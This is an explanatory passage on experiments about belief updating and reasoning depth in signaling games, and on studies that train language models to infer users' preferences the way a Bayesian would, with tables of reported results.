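After each move by one player, the other reported an estimate E of the mover's private value X and earned 0.5 − 0.1(E − X)². A player therefore maximizes their expected earnings by reporting the average value of X under their beliefs. The table compares the reports with the equilibrium prediction and with the true average X among players who made each move. An observer who knew how participants actually played and applied Bayes' rule would report the true average.

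| Action seen | Cost of backing down | Equilibrium belief | True average | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | Low | 0 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Enter | High | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Stay out | Low | Undefined | −1.80 | −1.16 |
| Stay out | High | −1.93 | −1.87 | −1.44 |
| Resist | Low | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Resist | High | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Give way | Low | −2.36 | −1.93 | −1.19 |
| Give way | High | −2.00 | −1.88 | −1.36 |

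All the reports moved from the prior average of zero toward the true average, but most didn't move far enough. Except after entry, they covered between 62% and 77% of the distance. Psychologists call this insufficient updating conservatism, and Tingley and Wang connect it with cursed equilibrium, in which players underestimate the link between other players' actions and their private information.

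When player 2 gave way, about a third of player 1s reported exactly zero, as if they had learned nothing. The other reports averaged about −2.0 with the high cost and −1.8 with the low cost, close to the truth. So at least in this case, the average shortfall came mainly from people who didn't update at all, whereas in the standard cursed model everyone updates partially.

Reports were most accurate after entry, the only move after which the observer's belief mattered for a later decision. After the other moves, either the game was over or the observer's best choice depended only on their own value. Low stakes can't fully explain the less accurate reports after those moves, because reporting zero after player 2 gave way lowered a person's expected earnings by about 0.36, when a perfect report earned 0.5.

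People also understood direct incentives better than indirect ones. They correctly inferred more from entry when backing down carried a large penalty. They should also have inferred more from resistance in that treatment, because weaker player 2s can risk resisting an opponent who may be bluffing. Their reported beliefs differed in the right direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

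With the low cost, some player 1s stayed out, although in equilibrium none would have. Player 2s' average reported belief of 0.58 after entry was therefore much closer to the truth than the equilibrium belief of zero. More than 90% of player 2s' decisions were optimal given their reported beliefs, assuming that player 1 would follow the equilibrium from then on.

### Which equilibrium people reach

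*An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (Banks, Camerer and Porter, 1990) tested the rules theorists use to choose between equilibria. In each game, the sender had one of two equally likely types and chose one of three messages, and the receiver then chose one of three actions. Participants changed partners every period, so they had little chance to build a reputation.

One of the games is close to the running example. It has two pooling equilibria, which we can call Manual and Guided because they give the two types of sender the same payoffs as the equilibria with those names. The intuitive criterion rejects the Guided equilibrium. The game also has a third message, which neither equilibrium uses. In the first five periods, 53% of outcomes fitted the Manual equilibrium and 13% fitted the Guided one. In the next five periods, the figures were 68% and 3%. In a longer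 run of 20 periods, all outcomes in the last ten periods fitted the Manual equilibrium.

This supports the criterion, but the senders didn't fully pool. In periods 6 to 10, 90% of experts chose Manual. Among novices, 50% chose Manual, 18% chose Guided, and 32% chose the third message. A receiver who trusted the equilibrium would have kept a belief of 0.5 in "expert" after Manual. With the actual frequencies, Bayes' rule gives 0.64 after Manual and 0.06 after the third message. Banks and colleagues found that senders tended to choose the equilibrium message that paid better for their own type, which often revealed that type.

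The theory did less well in the other games. In a game that tests divine equilibrium against the intuitive criterion, 43% of later outcomes fitted the divine equilibrium, 10% fitted the other equilibrium and 47% fitted neither. No refinement predicted behavior well in every game.

The path that players take to an equilibrium may explain some of this. Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, varied payoffs without changing the set of equilibria, and found that some variations made the less refined equilibrium more frequent. The running example suggests how this can happen when most users are experts. If experts at first pick Manual and novices at first pick Guided, observers learn to step in after Guided. Novices then switch to Manual, and everyone ends up there. If the payoffs instead led each type to start with the opposite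 mode, observers would learn to step in after Manual, and novices would switch to Guided, where the experts already were. Once the novices have switched, observers' belief about the unused mode is based on how people used to play, which the intuitive criterion doesn't consider.

*Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* tested a formal version of Brandts and Holt's idea. That version predicted the direction in which players changed strategies but not how quickly they changed. A more general learning model predicted the speed better.

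The criterion also predicted poorly in a case that resembles Stiglitz's objection. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms knew more than investors about their own prospects and could burn money to signal them. The reasoning behind the criterion often failed to predict the outcome when another sequential equilibrium was better for everyone. Investors based their bids mainly on what earlier signals had turned out to mean.

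People's own type also affects what they learn about the observer. *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* compared senders who drew a new type each period with senders who kept the same type throughout. Learning theory predicts that a self-confirming mistake can survive only in the second group, because its members never play as the other type. The experiment supported the predicted difference. Most real users are like the second group, so an expert, for example, rarely finds out how a machine treats novices.

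### How many steps ahead people reason

A person's actions also depend on how far they think through the other player's reasoning. An experiment by Fong, Wei James Chen and Po-Hsuan Lin measured this in 293 students in Taiwan (Fong 2024, *Essays in Behavioral Economics and Game Theory*, Caltech thesis).

In one family of games, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 100, and each earns more the closer their number is to a fraction of the other's. If the fraction is one half, it makes no sense to pick a number above 50. Someone who realizes that the opponent knows this won't pick one above 25, and repeating this reasoning leads to 1. In the other family, four players form a ring, and each one's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's. The last player has one action that is always best, so the others can work backward from it.

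Students played each game in two conditions. In one, they faced fully rational computers. The students learned that the computers maximized their own earnings, expected everyone else to do the same, and believed that everyone knew this about the computers. In the other, they faced choices that other students had made against the computers. No other participant gained or lost from a student's choices in either condition, so fairness and generosity couldn't affect the results.

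The table gives the percentage of students whose choices were consistent with each number of steps.

| Steps | Ring games, computers | Ring games, past human choices | Number games, computers | Number games, past human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 13 |
| 1 | 41 | 50 | 38 | 48 |
| 2 | 25 | 27 | 11 | 19 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 or more | 25 | 15 | 30 | 16 |

People reasoned further when they knew the opponent was fully rational. So some of the shallow reasoning in other experiments probably occurred because people expected their opponents to reason poorly. But even against the computers, most students stopped after one or two steps in the ring games, and about half took at most one step in the number games.

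A machine that assumes equilibrium reasoning would therefore be wrong about most of these people. Suppose, for illustration, that novices in the running example copy experts only if they reason at least two steps. Based on the computer condition, between 47% and 59% of novices would copy. At a prior of 0.4, the machine is indifferent when two-thirds of novices copy, so with fewer copying it should defer to everyone who picks Manual. It would earn between 0.65 and 0.72, compared with 0.6 in equilibrium. But novices could also discover by trial and error that copying works. If more than two-thirds copied, the same policy would earn less than 0.6.

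The machine might instead learn each person's level, if people keep the same level across games. Against the computers, 38% of students showed the same level in both families of games, while the percentages in the table imply that 26% would match by chance. With past human choices, 41% showed the same level, compared with 32% by chance. Fong gives higher chance figures, 33% and 40%, and concludes that levels are stable only against computers. But Fong's simulations draw both levels from the distribution of each student's lower level, which makes chance matches more common. With a separate distribution for each family, levels persist in both conditions.

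Relative levels were more stable. Against the computers, when one student reasoned further than another in one family of games, that order held in another family more than three times as often as it reversed. A machine could therefore learn something useful about who tends to reason further, but would still have to treat the exact number of steps as uncertain. These games had no private types, so they measure depth of reasoning, not what people infer from actions.

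*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a machine that tracks a person's level of reasoning during play. The human and the machine each choose 0 or 1, and the human wins if the choices match. A person at the lowest level expects the machine to repeat its last choice, so copies that choice. Each higher level responds to the one below, and after four levels the rules repeat. The machine keeps a belief about which level the person is using, allows for mistakes with a softmax rule, and learns how often the person changes level after a win or a loss.

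It beat 27 of 30 volunteers. Someone who chose at random with equal odds would have drawn with it on average, so the volunteers must have been predictable. The result doesn't prove that they reasoned in levels, because other kinds of pattern detection can also win. A machine from the 1950s, for example, won 5,218 of 9,795 plays by looking for patterns in people's past choices. Still, the machine that played the 30 volunteers made useful inferences about people who were trying to be unpredictable.

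### Language models and users' preferences

Most of the evidence on language models comes from a simpler problem, in which the user isn't trying to influence the model's belief. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users over five rounds. In each round, the model saw three flights that differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. It recommended one and then learned which the user preferred. There were 624 possible users, each with fixed preferences.

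This problem is small enough to solve exactly. The benchmark, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts with equal probability on every set of preferences and updates after each choice. The researchers tested each assistant on 100 new sets of flights after every round. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
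| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People acting as assistants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models learned little after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped much. Google Research's summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, says untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option.

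Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, even though the guesses were often wrong. The correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the assistant has had no chance to learn, while the Bayesian guess depends only on the evidence so far and so shows the model what to conclude from it. The Bayesian guesses also worked better for small Llama and Qwen models, and the training carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy on hotel recommendations, which were not part of this training, rose from 37% to 66%.

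Real people were harder to predict. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 participants as users, and many chose flights that didn't fit their stated preferences. Untrained models did well from the start, because most people share tastes such as a preference for low prices, but these models didn't improve with more evidence. The Bayesian-trained models did improve, and they outperformed the Bayesian Assistant. The Assistant assumes that users always choose the flight they like best, so one careless choice can make it rule out a person's real preferences. The trained models imitated it imperfectly, which may have protected them from that mistake.

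### Does the model hold a belief?

A model could give Bayesian answers without representing a probability distribution over users. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, using the same flight task and mainly the Gemma models. The Bayesian-trained model made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers and near chance for the original model.

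Its errors were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. Changing the order of the first four rounds made no significant difference to its accuracy. Under Bayes' rule, order is irrelevant when the type is fixed and each choice depends only on the type and the options.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained linear readouts to recover beliefs about the user from the models' internal activity. Both trained models encoded these beliefs in their middle layers, and the Bayesian-trained model's were closer to the Assistant's. The model trained on correct answers made poorer use of the beliefs it had. When the researchers gave it the other model's beliefs, its recommendations improved but remained worse than the other model's. In a game, a machine that holds an inconsistent belief and one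 that responds poorly to a good belief look the same from outside, but this experiment separates the two failures.

Other work puts the Bayesian calculation outside the model or trains the model to imitate it in more detail. *BED-LLM* (2025) finds that adding past questions and answers to a model's prompt often leaves it with beliefs that contradict those answers, and proposes a more robust way to derive the beliefs. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a model on a Bayesian teacher that chooses questions and updates on the replies. In a movie recommendation task, the trained model achieved a normalized rank of 0.10, where lower is better, against 0.16 for the strongest language model with comparable published results. In a task of identifying the hidden gates in a circuit, it scored 97.4% against 39.8%.

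### Users who anticipate the model's response

The simulated travelers had no reason to choose a worse flight to change the model's belief, so training on their choices produces something close to a literal machine. Such a model could match its Bayesian teacher exactly and still defer to too many novices once they start copying experts.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) comes closer to a strategic setting. Language models decided whether to convict a defendant as evidence arrived over three rounds, under conditions that favored the prosecution or the defense. Smaller models' stated beliefs were noisier and further from an approximate Bayesian benchmark. But the benchmark treats the pieces of evidence as independent, so it doesn't test whether a model can work out why an advocate chose to present them.

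None of these language-model studies measures whether a model correctly infers the type of a user who gains by misleading it. Tingley and Wang's method could measure this. Researchers could pay people assigned the role of novice whenever the model defers to them, let them learn how it responds, and ask the model after each choice how likely the person is to be an expert. The correct answer would be the share of experts among the people who made that choice.
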